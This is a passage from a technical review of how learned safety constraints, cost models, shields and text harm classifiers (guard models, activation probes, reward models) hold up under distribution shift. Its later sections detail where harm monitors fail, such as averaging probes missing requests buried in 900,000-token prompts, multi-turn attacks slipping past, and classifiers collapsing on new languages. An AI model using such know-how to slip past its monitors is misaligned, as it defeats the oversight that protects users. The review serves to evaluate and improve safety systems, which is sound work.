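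1. The first policy has no constraint and some randomness, so it visits every state with positive probability.
2. The expert also acts with some randomness. It visits every state outside the tube with positive probability and never enters the tube.
3. The outer step trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The best classifier gives each state the score log(ρ_policy / ρ_expert), where each ρ is the frequency of visits to that state.
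4. The score is infinite exactly where the expert's frequency is zero, which is the tube.

Step 2 is a strong assumption. If the expert never visits part of the safe region, the score is infinite there too, and the learned constraint forbids those safe states as well as the tube. Combining many tasks can cover states that one expert misses. The proof also assumes that failure is certain inside the tube, but the formal definition includes states from which only the worst disturbance, such as a gust of wind, would cause failure. An expert might pass through some of those states unharmed in calm weather, and the learned constraint would then not forbid them.

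Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a Dubins car, a simple model whose state is a position and a heading. The car had to get past a round obstacle in wind. Its default forward speed was 0.6, and the controls could change this by up to 1.5 in the agile version and 0.7 in the sluggish one. The agile car could reverse at 0.9 and the sluggish one at only 0.1, while the wind blew at up to 0.6 along each axis. The team trained constraint networks on about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and computed the true tubes separately with a numerical solver.

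The agile car's tube nearly matched the obstacle, while the sluggish car's was clearly larger. In both cases, the learned constraint resembled the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the experts seldom visited. The evidence is mainly visual, because the accuracy scores are labelled as a comparison with the failure set, not the tube. The agile car's near match may explain why researchers had not noticed the difference earlier, since much of the previous work used agile systems, for which the tube and the failure set nearly coincide.

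### Moving a constraint between agile and sluggish systems

Qadri and colleagues work out what happens when a constraint learned on one system is used on another, but they do not test this experimentally. They assume that the failure set lies inside the agile system's tube, which lies inside the sluggish system's tube.

A constraint learned from a sluggish system is too cautious for an agile one. A car that can stop in 40 metres would have to start braking 80 metres from the wall. The agile system stays safe but loses reward, and some tasks become impossible, such as any that start with the car 60 metres from the wall at 20 m/s.

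When a constraint learned from an agile system is applied to a sluggish one, the result depends on how the sluggish system uses it. Qadri and colleagues consider a planner that optimises whole trajectories under the new system's own dynamics, which determines which forbidden states the system can still avoid. If the source system is so agile that its tube equals the failure set, the planner finds the same policy as it would with the sluggish system's own tube.

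For a moderately agile source, the paper concludes that the planner would be too cautious, but the paper's own assumptions imply that it would not be. The learned constraint contains the failure set, so a planner that obeys it never fails and must therefore stay out of the sluggish system's tube. Conversely, a planner that stays out of that tube also obeys the learned constraint, which lies inside it, so the two requirements are equivalent. In the braking example, the constraint learned from the better car forbids being within 40 metres of the wall at 20 m/s, within 10 metres at 10 m/s, and so on. A car with half the braking power, travelling at 20 m/s, can obey this only if it starts to brake at 80 metres, which is also when it would have to brake to avoid the wall.

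Many safety systems do not plan ahead. A one-step filter, for example, blocks an action only if the next state is forbidden. Qadri and colleagues do not analyse this case, but their definitions imply that it can be dangerous. With the better car's constraint, the filter lets the weaker car continue at 20 m/s until it is 40 metres from the wall. From there, the car hits the wall at 14 m/s even under full braking. The predicted cost is zero until that point, so it does not reveal the decoupling before the crash is unavoidable.

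| Constraint learned on | Used on | Planner starts to brake at | One-step filter intervenes at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brakes | Strong brakes | 40 m (correct) | 40 m (correct) |
| Weak brakes | Strong brakes | 80 m (too cautious) | 80 m (too cautious) |
| Strong brakes | Weak brakes | 80 m (correct) | 40 m (too late) |

The tube suits a one-step filter well on the system it was learned from, because from any state outside the tube, some action keeps the system outside it. A developer who has seen the filter work there could easily expect it to work on a heavier vehicle too.

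### An explicit cost or a corrected reward

Yue and colleagues compare two ways to represent the information in the demonstrations. One learns an explicit cost function, then trains new policies with that cost constrained. The other learns a correction to the reward, a penalty that makes the expert's behaviour optimal without a constraint. The correction is easier to learn. With a discount factor of 0.7, the bound on the number of samples it needs is lower by a factor of about 11, ignoring constants.

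A reward correction inferred from demonstrations can fail when the rewards change. In one example, an agent can take a path worth 2 through an unsafe state or a safe path worth 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A correction of −1.5 at the unsafe state explains this choice, since it reduces the unsafe path's value to 0.5. In the target environment, the unsafe path is worth 2.5 and the safe one 0.5. The same correction reduces the unsafe path's value only to 1, so the agent still takes it. An explicit rule never to enter the unsafe state would still hold, because no reward can compensate for breaking it.

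They also worked the example out on a grid of ten squares, with a reward of 10 at the goal and a correction of −3 at the forbidden square. At the decisive square, the forbidden step is worth −3 + 4.9 = 1.9 and the safe step is worth 2.4. When the goal's reward doubles and some safe squares become slippery, the forbidden step is worth 6.8 and the safe step about 4.0. The slippery squares make little difference, because any goal reward above about 12 makes the forbidden step better even on the original grid.

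A correction of −1,000 would have explained the expert's behavior just as well and still worked after this change. The demonstrations only set a minimum size for the penalty, and a method that learns a small one leaves little margin for such changes. Developers who know the largest reward the agent could earn can choose a penalty large enough to outweigh it, so that the penalty acts much like a hard constraint.

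The safety lemma of Yue and colleagues applies only to hard constraints. It shows that the learned cost keeps the agent away from any state-action pair that is critical in both the source and target environments. A pair is critical if it would earn more than the expert's behaviour, so a constraint must have ruled it out. The lemma does not cover dangers that exist only in the target environment.

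The proof also assumes that the cost is attached to the critical action. In the grid example, the cost is attached to the forbidden square, and the step towards it is critical only because it leads there. If the same step leads to a different dangerous square under new dynamics, and the source expert never had a reason to enter that square, the learned cost may not block the step, even though it is critical in both environments.

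Soft constraints lose the guarantee entirely, because a policy may visit a costly state as long as it does so late or rarely enough. Yue and colleagues give a case in which entering a square has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8 (ignoring the discount, which affects every figure equally). The expert avoids the square, and a learned cost of 0.85 explains this, since it is also above the limit. In the target environment, the step into the square succeeds only 90% of the time. The predicted cost is then 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, which is under the limit, while the true cost is 0.9, which is over it. The same failure occurs whenever the step's chance of success is between 80% and about 94%. Nobody would have noticed the error of 0.15 in the source environment, because it did not change the agent's behaviour.

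Even under soft constraints, explicit costs keep one advantage, because a change in rewards does not alter the predicted cost of any given policy. In one test, Yue and colleagues raised the goal's reward in steps from 1 to 2. The explicit cost produced safe behaviour throughout, while the corrected reward produced safe behaviour up to 1.4 and unsafe behaviour from 1.6.

The main experiments used four grids of 49 squares with different layouts of forbidden squares. In the source environment, 5% of moves were random and the goal was worth 1. In the target environments, 10% of moves were random and the goal was worth 2, 7, 7 and 15. The corrected reward reached good performance sooner in the source but led to unsafe policies in the targets. With the explicit cost, the policies' true cost in the targets fell to zero and their reward approached the expert's. Raising the reward up to fifteenfold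 is a severe test of a fixed penalty, but the correction also failed on a simulated running robot when the reward rose by only 10% and the observations became noisier.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour found a similar problem in the reverse setting. On a grid of 36 squares, they learned one reward that took the known constraints into account and a second that ignored them and so had to absorb their effect. With the original constraints in place, the second reward's policy fell short of the expert's by only 0.01. When they lifted the constraints, the gap grew to 0.59, compared with 0.002 for the first reward.

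### Where the two 2025 papers agree

Yue and colleagues conclude that explicit costs transfer more safely than corrected rewards, while Qadri and colleagues warn against carelessly transferring learned constraints between systems. These conclusions are compatible because, in both papers, a hard constraint still holds when the rewards change, but the learned constraint depends on the source dynamics.

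The two papers differ mainly in what they change. Yue and colleagues change the rewards a great deal and the dynamics slightly. An agent on their grids has no momentum and can stop on any square, so apart from random slips its tube is just the forbidden squares. These experiments therefore could not have revealed the problem with weak brakes. Qadri and colleagues change how strongly a system can steer and brake, which moves the tube, but their theorem covers only hard constraints, not a learned cost of 0.85 where the true cost is 1.

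Both papers also rely on more expert data than developers usually have. Yue and colleagues assume that they can ask for the expert's action in any state, and Qadri and colleagues need demonstrations from the whole safe region. Yue and colleagues bound how much performance can be lost by transferring a learned cost between finite environments with the same true constraint. The bound grows with the error in the learned cost and the difference between the environments' dynamics, but it holds only if every policy visits every permitted state with some minimum frequency.

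### Remedies

Demonstrations from several tasks reduce the excess caution that comes from poor coverage. Kim and colleagues tested this in a maze that the Ant had to cross by ten different routes. A constraint learned from a single task included walls that were not in the maze and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and taking their average or maximum also failed, but training one constraint on all ten tasks approximately recovered the maze. The dynamics were the same in every task, so training on several tasks brings the learned constraint closer to the source system's tube but does not make it fit another system.

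Demonstrations from systems with different dynamics address that problem more directly. Qadri and colleagues propose learning one constraint per system and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids, which should approximate the failure set. If the tubes are nested, however, this intersection is the tube of the most agile system, and adding less agile systems doesn't change it. The intersection also misses every dangerous state that any one of the constraints misses, so if five constraints each independently miss 5% of the dangerous states, the intersection misses 23%.

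Expert time is expensive, so it matters which dynamics the expert demonstrates under. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, first collect demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then repeatedly choose the set that would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. They needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. The same approach might help with constraints, which have a similar ambiguity.

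Another remedy separates the task from the constraint. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (Jang, Song and Park, 2023) learns a single reward that explains the demonstrations and splits it into two parts. The first part explains as much of the behaviour as it can using only features that the developers have marked as relevant to the task. The remainder becomes the constraint. This resembles the corrected reward that failed in the grids, but on a new task the method sets a limit equal to the highest cost in any demonstration and adjusts the weight of the penalty during training, so that a larger task reward can't simply outweigh the penalty.

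In the main test by Jang and colleagues, a simulated tray had to carry an object without letting it tilt more than 15 degrees. They learned the constraint from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object and tested it in 6,000 environments, some with new objects. The method succeeded in up to 89% of cases, and on new objects it outperformed the next best method by up to 72%. A real robot arm that had learned from 16 demonstrations with a bar also carried a T-shaped object without large tilts. A new object changes how the load moves, so these tests involved different dynamics. But Jang and colleagues also trained a new policy for each new situation, which let the robot learn which tilts it could still correct, and a one-step filter with the same constraint could not have learned this.

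Qadri and colleagues also suggest learning the constraint from features that do not depend on the dynamics. Suppose the braking car's constraint can use only position, not speed. The expert sometimes creeps right up to the wall, so the demonstrations include every position in front of the wall and the learned constraint forbids only the wall itself. This constraint suits cars with any brakes if a planner works out when each car must start to slow down, but a one-step filter would intervene only at the wall. Anwar and colleagues similarly trained the constraint for the point-shaped robot on the Ant's position alone, because the Ant's other measurements had no meaning for a robot without legs.

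## Control benchmarks with changed dynamics

In a simulator, researchers know the true cost of every step because they wrote the rule that computes it, so they can tell whether the cost model has stopped tracking the constraint or the policy is breaking the constraint even though the cost model is correct. By the error identity, the amount by which a policy exceeds its cost limit is the predicted overshoot plus the cost model's error. Suppose the limit is 40 and a robot's true cost rises to 55 on a slippery floor. If the predicted cost is 54, the cost model works and the policy has failed. If the predicted cost is 38, the cost model has failed, and an operator who saw only the prediction would think the robot was safe. Researchers can also train a second policy in the new environment with the true cost. If that policy also exceeds the limit, a better cost model would not have been enough.

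In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell studied an early form of cost-model failure in learned rewards. In small grid worlds, a learned reward could fit its training data while relying on an incidental feature of the environment.

### Learning a cost from labelled segments

Under the labelling scheme of Chirra and colleagues, one unsafe moment makes a whole segment unsafe, so the obvious way to learn from the labels is to multiply the steps' probabilities of being safe. But for 1,000 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, the product is about 0.00004, and numbers this small make training unstable. Chirra and colleagues instead give every step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier. With enough data, its estimate for a state and action is

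P(safe) = g / (g + b),

where g and b are how often the pair occurs in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if this probability is below ½, and 0 otherwise.

How much this rule overestimates cost depends on the policy that produced the feedback. Suppose the evaluator labels whole episodes and a robot hits something in 60% of them. Its starting position occurs in every episode, so P(safe) is 0.4 and the model treats the position as unsafe. If the robot had accidents in 20% of episodes, the model would treat the same position as safe. Labeling each step separately removes the problem but takes the evaluator more work.

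To save labels, the evaluator sees only trajectories that contain enough new states. The method converts each state's readings into a code made of the signs of several random weighted sums, and a state is new if no labelled state has the same code. This produced about 1,950 queries on average and worked better than random or uncertainty-based selection with 2,000 queries. However, doubling every reading leaves the signs unchanged, so a state with exactly twice the readings of a labelled state counts as familiar. A familiar state whose true cost has changed does not trigger a query either, so the method cannot detect concept shift.

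Chirra and colleagues tested the method on 11 benchmark tasks, using a script that simulated the evaluator from the true cost. In seven tasks, performance came within about 80% of the best run with a known cost. In one task, a simple robot, Point, had to reach goals among obstacles with a cost limit of 40. It earned a return of 24.7 at a true cost of 35.1, compared with 26.2 and 34.2 for the best run with a known cost. Li and colleagues' robot, described earlier, earned about a quarter of the available return with the same method. Chirra and colleagues used single-step labels for the goal task, which may explain part of the difference.

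### A frozen cost on a new body

Chirra and colleagues then froze the cost learned with Point and used it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot, from scratch. They compared this Doggo with one trained on the true cost, averaging three runs of each. In the Circle task, the robot has to stay within a boundary.

| Task | Cost used to train Doggo | Return | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | True cost | 2.69 | 0.63% of steps |
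| Circle | Learned with Point | 2.00 | 0.18% of steps |
| Goal (limit 40) | True cost | 1.45 | 40.9 |
| Goal (limit 40) | Learned with Point | 1.20 | 37.3 |

The body and its dynamics changed, while the task, the true cost rule and the learned cost stayed the same. Training on the learned cost did not make Doggo less safe than training on the true cost, which is a better result than the relearning failures with frozen rewards. In Circle, where the evaluator had labelled whole episodes, Doggo was safer but got less reward, as would happen if the cost model overestimated the cost. In Goal, where the labels covered single steps, the differences were within the variation between runs. The Doggo trained on the true cost slightly exceeded the limit in Goal, which the learned cost model cannot have caused.

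Two choices made the transfer easier. The cost model used only readings about goals, boundaries and obstacles, which mean the same thing for both robots. It did not use the robot's own speed or acceleration. A new policy was trained for Doggo, so it could learn that robot's stopping distance.

Because overestimating cost lowers reward, Chirra and colleagues also tried raising the cost limit to compensate. This improved performance in the one task they tested, but safety is guaranteed only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, which nobody knows in advance. A shift can also shrink the overestimate. If the limit is 10 and the model overestimates by 5, a raised limit of 15 is safe. In a new environment where the robot rarely visits the misjudged states, the overestimate might be only 1, and the true cost could reach 14.

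### Policies on unseen diabetes patients

In the diabetes testbed of Kwon and colleagues, an agent recommends insulin doses and meals, and a fixed formula rather than a learned function computes the cost from the patient's blood glucose. The formula penalises levels below 70 or above 180 mg/dL, and adds heavier penalties below 54 and above 250. The formula is the same for every patient, but patients differ in how they absorb food and respond to insulin, and the agent cannot observe those traits directly.

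Kwon and colleagues combined eight training algorithms with three conditions (type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump and type 2 without one) and three age groups. For each of the 72 combinations, they trained on one patient and tested on nine others. Training episodes lasted one simulated day, and tests lasted seven.

One algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose between 70 and 180 only 37% of the time on the training patients, so it had failed before any shift. The other seven averaged 85.8% on the training patients and 75.4% on the new ones, a loss of about two and a half hours a day. Their individual losses ranged from 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. All seven had more than 80% of time in range and a clinical risk index below 5 on the training patients, but none met either target on the new ones. Training on one patient is a severe test, and policies trained on several would probably lose less.

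### What the shield recovered

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, which checks a finished policy's actions before the patient receives them. It combines the policy's most probable insulin doses with every possible meal size and forecasts glucose for the next two hours. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL (a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70) or rises too high, the shield makes that action much less likely. If glucose is already below 60, a fixed rule recommends carbohydrates and discourages insulin. Between 60 and 80, the forecast check is off because small errors there had caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

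The shield increased time in range by an average of 5.2 points for type 1 diabetes, 8.6 for type 2 with a pump and 4.6 for type 2 without one, across the seven algorithms that had trained successfully. Together, these gains recovered more than half of the average loss. Results ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 14. Without a pump, three algorithms gained time in range but had more variable glucose, probably because the shield's rescue meals caused sudden rises.

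A simpler shield with fixed rules and no forecasts shows why looking ahead matters. These are the results for type 1 patients with PPO-Lag, an algorithm that puts more weight on cost whenever the policy exceeds its limit:

| Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| Fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Forecasts | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

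The fixed rules prevented most low glucose but caused so much high glucose that patients spent less time in range than with no shield.

### How the shield's predictor fared

The forecasting shield reintroduces a learned safety score into a system whose cost formula was exact. The shield treats an action as unsafe if the forecast for that action crosses a threshold, so an error in the forecast can let a dangerous dose through.

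The predictor combines several learned glucose patterns and fits their weights to each patient's recent history. On days held out from its training data, its average absolute error was 2.8 mg/dL. Its root-mean-square error was 4.4 mg/dL, and Kwon and colleagues set the margin at 10 mg/dL, roughly twice that. On unseen patients, the average absolute error ranged from 8.1 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30.0 mg/dL for children with type 1. The mean over the nine groups was 14.7 mg/dL, about five times the error on held-out days, and the average error exceeded the margin in five groups. Fitting the weights to each patient instead of using one set per diabetes type reduced the error by only 1% to 10%.

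This undermines the shield's theoretical guarantee. The theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than the margin during the two hours. An action that passes the check then keeps glucose at 70 or above with the same probability. Only overestimates matter, but with an average error of 30 in either direction, a margin of 10 is hard to justify. The theorem also applies to each action separately, so with 20 dangerous candidates and α = 1%, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 20%.

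The shield can still be useful without the guarantee, since even a poor forecast can rule out the worst doses. More accurate forecasts did not always bring a larger benefit. Forecasts were worst for type 1 patients, who still gained slightly more than type 2 patients without a pump. Neither forecast error nor time in range measures what share of dangerous doses the shield catches.

### Margins that grow with prediction error

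A fixed margin becomes too small when the predictor gets worse. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, tested a shield with an adjustable margin on simulated robots. The robots do not know their gravity, friction, mass, damping or inertia. The predictor estimates the next state as

b₁g₁(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a),

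where the functions g stay fixed after training and the agent refits the weights b to the movements it has just observed. The shield then uses conformal prediction, which sets the margin from recent errors so that about 98% of new errors should fall within it. It rejects an action if the robot could come too close to an obstacle after allowing for this margin. If no candidate passes, it picks the one with the best safety score.

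In training, the hidden parameters varied between 0.3 and 1.7. The tests used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 and also added obstacles, so the results mix two kinds of shift. The cost was a fixed rule based on distance to obstacles, so the results concern the policy and the predictor, not a learned cost function. Across the tasks, the shield combined with a safety penalty during training gave a good balance of high return and few violations. Although the rival methods knew the hidden parameters, some violated the constraint more often and others earned much less reward.

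The theoretical guarantee is weak. It limits the violation rate to δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the chance that the predictor's error exceeds the margin and ε is the share of steps on which no candidate action passes. With δ = 2%, as in the experiments, and ε = 5%, the limit is 6.9%. Even with ε = 0, the limit is 2%, while the base algorithm without a shield violated the constraint on only 0.6% to 2.5% of steps across eight tasks. In one of those tasks, the unshielded rate was 2.2%, and the full method's rate ranged from 1.8% to 2.7% depending on how many candidate actions it considered. Kwon and colleagues blame large prediction errors, which can make the shield choose the wrong action.

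An important advantage of an adjustable margin is that the robot can measure the predictor's error without labels, by observing where it ended up one step after acting. A cost model can be corrected only if someone supplies the true cost. But the robot needs time to collect prediction errors, and it spends the first 100 steps of each episode without the margin, when it knows least about the new dynamics.

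### When the cost itself changes

A robot may also face a new cost when the environment's dynamics have not changed, for example because obstacles have moved. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) separate the features an agent will encounter from their costs. Their method describes each state and action by a list of features, φ, and predicts the immediate cost as w · φ, where w is a list of weights. It also learns M, the expected discounted total of each feature after an action. The expected future cost is then w · M.

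Suppose moving left leads to an expected 3 steps in room A and 1 in room B. If only room A is costly, the cost weights w are (1, 0) and the predicted cost is 3. If the obstacles move to room B, w becomes (0, 1) and the predicted cost is 1. The agent can learn the new w from immediate costs without relearning how it moves. Girstl and colleagues report that their agent adapts within a few interactions in a two-dimensional maze.

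This test applies concept shift to a learned cost model, but the agent still receives the true cost and can use it to correct the model. The correction must be linear in the learned features. M also depends on the policy, so it becomes less accurate as the agent changes its route in response to the new costs.

Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with obstacles and goals mostly near the centre of the environment, then tested them with both mostly near the edges. Some tests used a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles that the agent could not see. The agent's network stayed fixed, but its input included a record of earlier episodes with their rewards and costs. Over successive episodes, returns rose and costs fell, and nearly all episodes stayed within the cost budget.

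This is good evidence that a policy can adapt when costs move, but it doesn't test whether a learned cost function stays accurate. The agent discovers an obstacle only by stepping on it and receiving the true cost. An agent with only a frozen cost model would not receive that signal.

### The missing measurement

The tests change different things, and most of them concern the policy or the predictor:

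| Test | What changed | What stayed fixed | What the result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirra and colleagues, new robot | Body and dynamics | True cost rule and learned cost | New policy directly, cost model indirectly |
| Kwon and colleagues, diabetes | Patients' physiology | Cost formula and trained policy | Policy and predictor |
| Kwon and colleagues, robots | Hidden parameters and number of obstacles | Cost rule | Policy and predictor |
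| Girstl and colleagues | Where costs occur | Dynamics | Refitting of the cost model |
| Moeini and colleagues, moved obstacles | Where costs and goals occur | Dynamics and network | Policy |

Few studies measure a learned cost's error directly. Chirra and colleagues plotted learned against true cost for Point, the robot used to collect the training data. The two matched closely in the goal task, and the learned cost was slightly too high in Circle. For Doggo, they reported the return and the true cost but not the predicted cost, so the model's error after the change of body cannot be determined from their results.

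The simulator could have supplied that figure with almost no extra work, because both costs can be computed for the same episodes. If Doggo's predicted cost in the goal task had been 40, for example, its true cost of 37.3 would mean that the model overestimated by 2.7. False alarms could still offset missed collisions in this average, so a good test would also report the catch rate and the false-alarm rate on the new robot.

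## Text harm models on new kinds of input

Researchers test harm models on benchmarks, which are collections of texts that people or other models have labelled harmful or benign. They rely on these labels because nobody can compute the true harm of a message the way a simulator computes the true cost of a collision. Testing a model on a benchmark unlike its training data measures the effect of a distribution shift, provided the benchmark and the training data define harm in the same way.

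### New topics and communities

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released an early benchmark of this kind, CivilComments-WILDS, in 2021. It groups comments from news sites by whether they are toxic and which identities they mention, such as Muslim or female. A standard classifier correctly labeled 92% of all comments but only 56% of those in the worst group. A site with many comments from that group would get much less accurate moderation than the average suggests.

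The performance of guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as harmful, also varies a great deal between collections. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) tested four guard models and two classifiers that use the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 and were trained only on the WildGuardMix collection. The table gives macro F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 for a class combines the share of its members that the model finds with the share of the model's labels for that class that are correct. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and benign classes.

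| Model | HarmBench | WildGuardMix | XSTest | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 97.6 | 74.8 | 86.9 | 77.4 | 52.9 |
| Guard B | 67.3 | 57.1 | 80.6 | 75.9 | 66.4 |
| Guard C | 78.4 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 71.8 |
| Guard D | 98.1 | 86.8 | 93.9 | 81.5 | 78.9 |
| Simple classifier on Llama | 93.1 | 77.9 | 89.6 | 63.7 | 52.8 |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt's classifier on Llama | 97.6 | 86.3 | 93.7 | 69.5 | 64.9 |

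Guard A scores 30 points higher than Guard B on HarmBench but 14 points lower on ToxicChat, so a developer who chose between them using only one benchmark could easily pick the wrong one.

F1 also depends on how common harm is, so these gaps don't measure how far the catch rate fell. If its catch rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, the harm model in the recurring example would have a macro F1 of 92 on a collection that is half harmful and 69 on traffic that is 2% harmful. ToxicChat consists of real messages to a chatbot, few of which are toxic, so label shift may explain part of the low scores on it.

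Some studies of activation probes do report catch rates. A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a message is harmful from a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the message. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for four models on XSTest, a collection of prompts in which the safe ones deliberately contain alarming words (one asks how to kill a Python process). Tsatsos then tested the probes on another collection, OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench, because harmful prompts there received lower scores.

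At their default threshold, the probes caught 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts. They also flagged 29% to 42% of its harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. A developer who measured false alarms only on ordinary instructions would conclude that the probes almost never block legitimate users.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) pairs 70 harmful requests with 70 harmless ones on the same topics. The harmful request in a pair can score higher than the harmless one, but the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap across pairs. A filter applies one threshold to every topic, so lowering the threshold to catch more harmful requests also blocks more legitimate work, such as a security researcher's analysis of harmful instructions.

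### New languages

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of new prompts and new responses separately. Their reward model predicts which of two summaries of an English text people prefer. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
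|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. Some of this drop may come from the quality of the translations, since a poor translation can make the better summary worse.

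Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, after sorting predictions into bins by confidence. LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted random words to see how this error changes with the size of the shift. With a moderate number of changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original data.

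This makes low confidence less useful as a warning, because confidence drops only when the text is close to nonsense. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the original preference labels may no longer apply to such text. Their results on translated text resembled those for a moderate shift, with about 15% of words changed.

A larger drop occurred at PAN 2026, a text analysis competition. In one task, entrants had to decide whether the reasoning an AI model wrote in answer to a query was safe. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, trained a classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model. Its macro F1, the metric the organisers used to rank entries, was 0.834 in validation and 0.448 on the test. Flipping a coin would score about 0.5 on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases.

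This drop can't be attributed to the new languages alone, because the texts also differed in length. The training texts were in one language and were 8,000 to 12,000 characters long, while the test texts covered more than 15 languages and averaged 424 characters. Nobody tested short texts in the original language or long texts in the new ones, so the separate effects of language and length are unknown.

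Validation scores were a poor guide to which classifier to use. A simpler classifier based on word counts scored lower than XLM-RoBERTa in validation (0.793) but higher on the test (0.500). Condrey describes XLM-RoBERTa's test score as the lowest, although two of the other methods he lists scored about 0.35. He did better by checking separately whether the query was harmful and whether the answer contained a refusal in any of 22 languages. This scored 0.640, and combining it with other signals raised the score to 0.660, compared with 0.75 for the winning entry.

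A guard model for one region must handle the local language and rate of harm. *TWGuard* (2026) compares two versions of a guard model for Taiwanese users, one trained on a natural mix of data, in which harm is rare, and one on a balanced mix. The version trained on the natural mix raised fewer false alarms but caught slightly less of the harmful content (lower recall). Lipton and colleagues showed that balanced data is better for estimating a changing harm rate, so a developer might train the guard model on one mix and calculate its error rates on another.

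### Longer conversations

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on several kinds of input, including long prompts. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives false-alarm rates for ordinary coding requests in long prompts and for harmless conversations about cybersecurity.

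| Classifier | Catch rate, short | Catch rate, long | Catch rate, multi-turn | False alarms, long | False alarms, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 86.3% | 0.9% | 36.7% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 88.6% | 98.3% | 94.6% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 90.0% | 12.1% | 64.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 90.6% | 98.7% | 70.7% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
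| Probe selected by the team | 91.4% | 97.0% | 73.8% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 91.4% | 93.9% | 86.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The first probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short harmful request barely changes the score of a long prompt. If each token of the request scores 10 points higher than an ordinary token, a 100-token request in a 900,000-token prompt raises the average by only about 0.001 points.

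Using the highest score avoids dilution but gives harmless text more chances to set off an alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one. The second probe takes the highest value of a moving average, and it flagged three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations. (The percentages suggest that there were only 61 of these conversations, so the multi-turn false-alarm rates are rough.)

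An operator watching the averaging probe's flag rate could easily mistake its failure for an improvement in users' behavior. If 2% of traffic were harmful, a move from short to long prompts would lower the flag rate from about 2.8% to 0.5%.

The probe the team selected weights tokens by learned importance, averages them within windows of ten and uses the highest average. It learned only from short prompts yet caught 97% of the harmful long ones. Training on long prompts also worked but required 22 times the resources. Neither approach reliably caught attacks in multi-turn conversations, where even the selected probe missed about a quarter.

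Kramár and colleagues compared classifiers using a single weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. The plain attention probe had a slightly lower weighted error (3.5%) than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (3.7%), although it missed 88% of attacks in long prompts and Flash-Lite missed 55%. This weighting suits a service that must rarely interrupt ordinary users, but it can hide an almost complete failure on one kind of input.

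Giving a detector more of the conversation does not necessarily help. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tests a detector that uses a language model's gradients and finds that scoring a single turn worked better than every setting that included more context. It recommends thresholds that account for length.

### Responses from another model

When developers replace a chatbot, the harm model has to score responses written in a different style. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, studied how this affects two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model is a separate network trained to score responses. An implicit one comes from Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model directly on people's comparisons of responses. Its reward for a response is proportional to the logarithm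 of the factor by which training changed the response's probability.

On data like the training data, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On other data, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most. To test a change in the responses alone, Lin and colleagues kept the prompts, had versions of Llama 3 write new answers, and had GPT-4 supply the preferences. The explicit model did better in that test and when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles.

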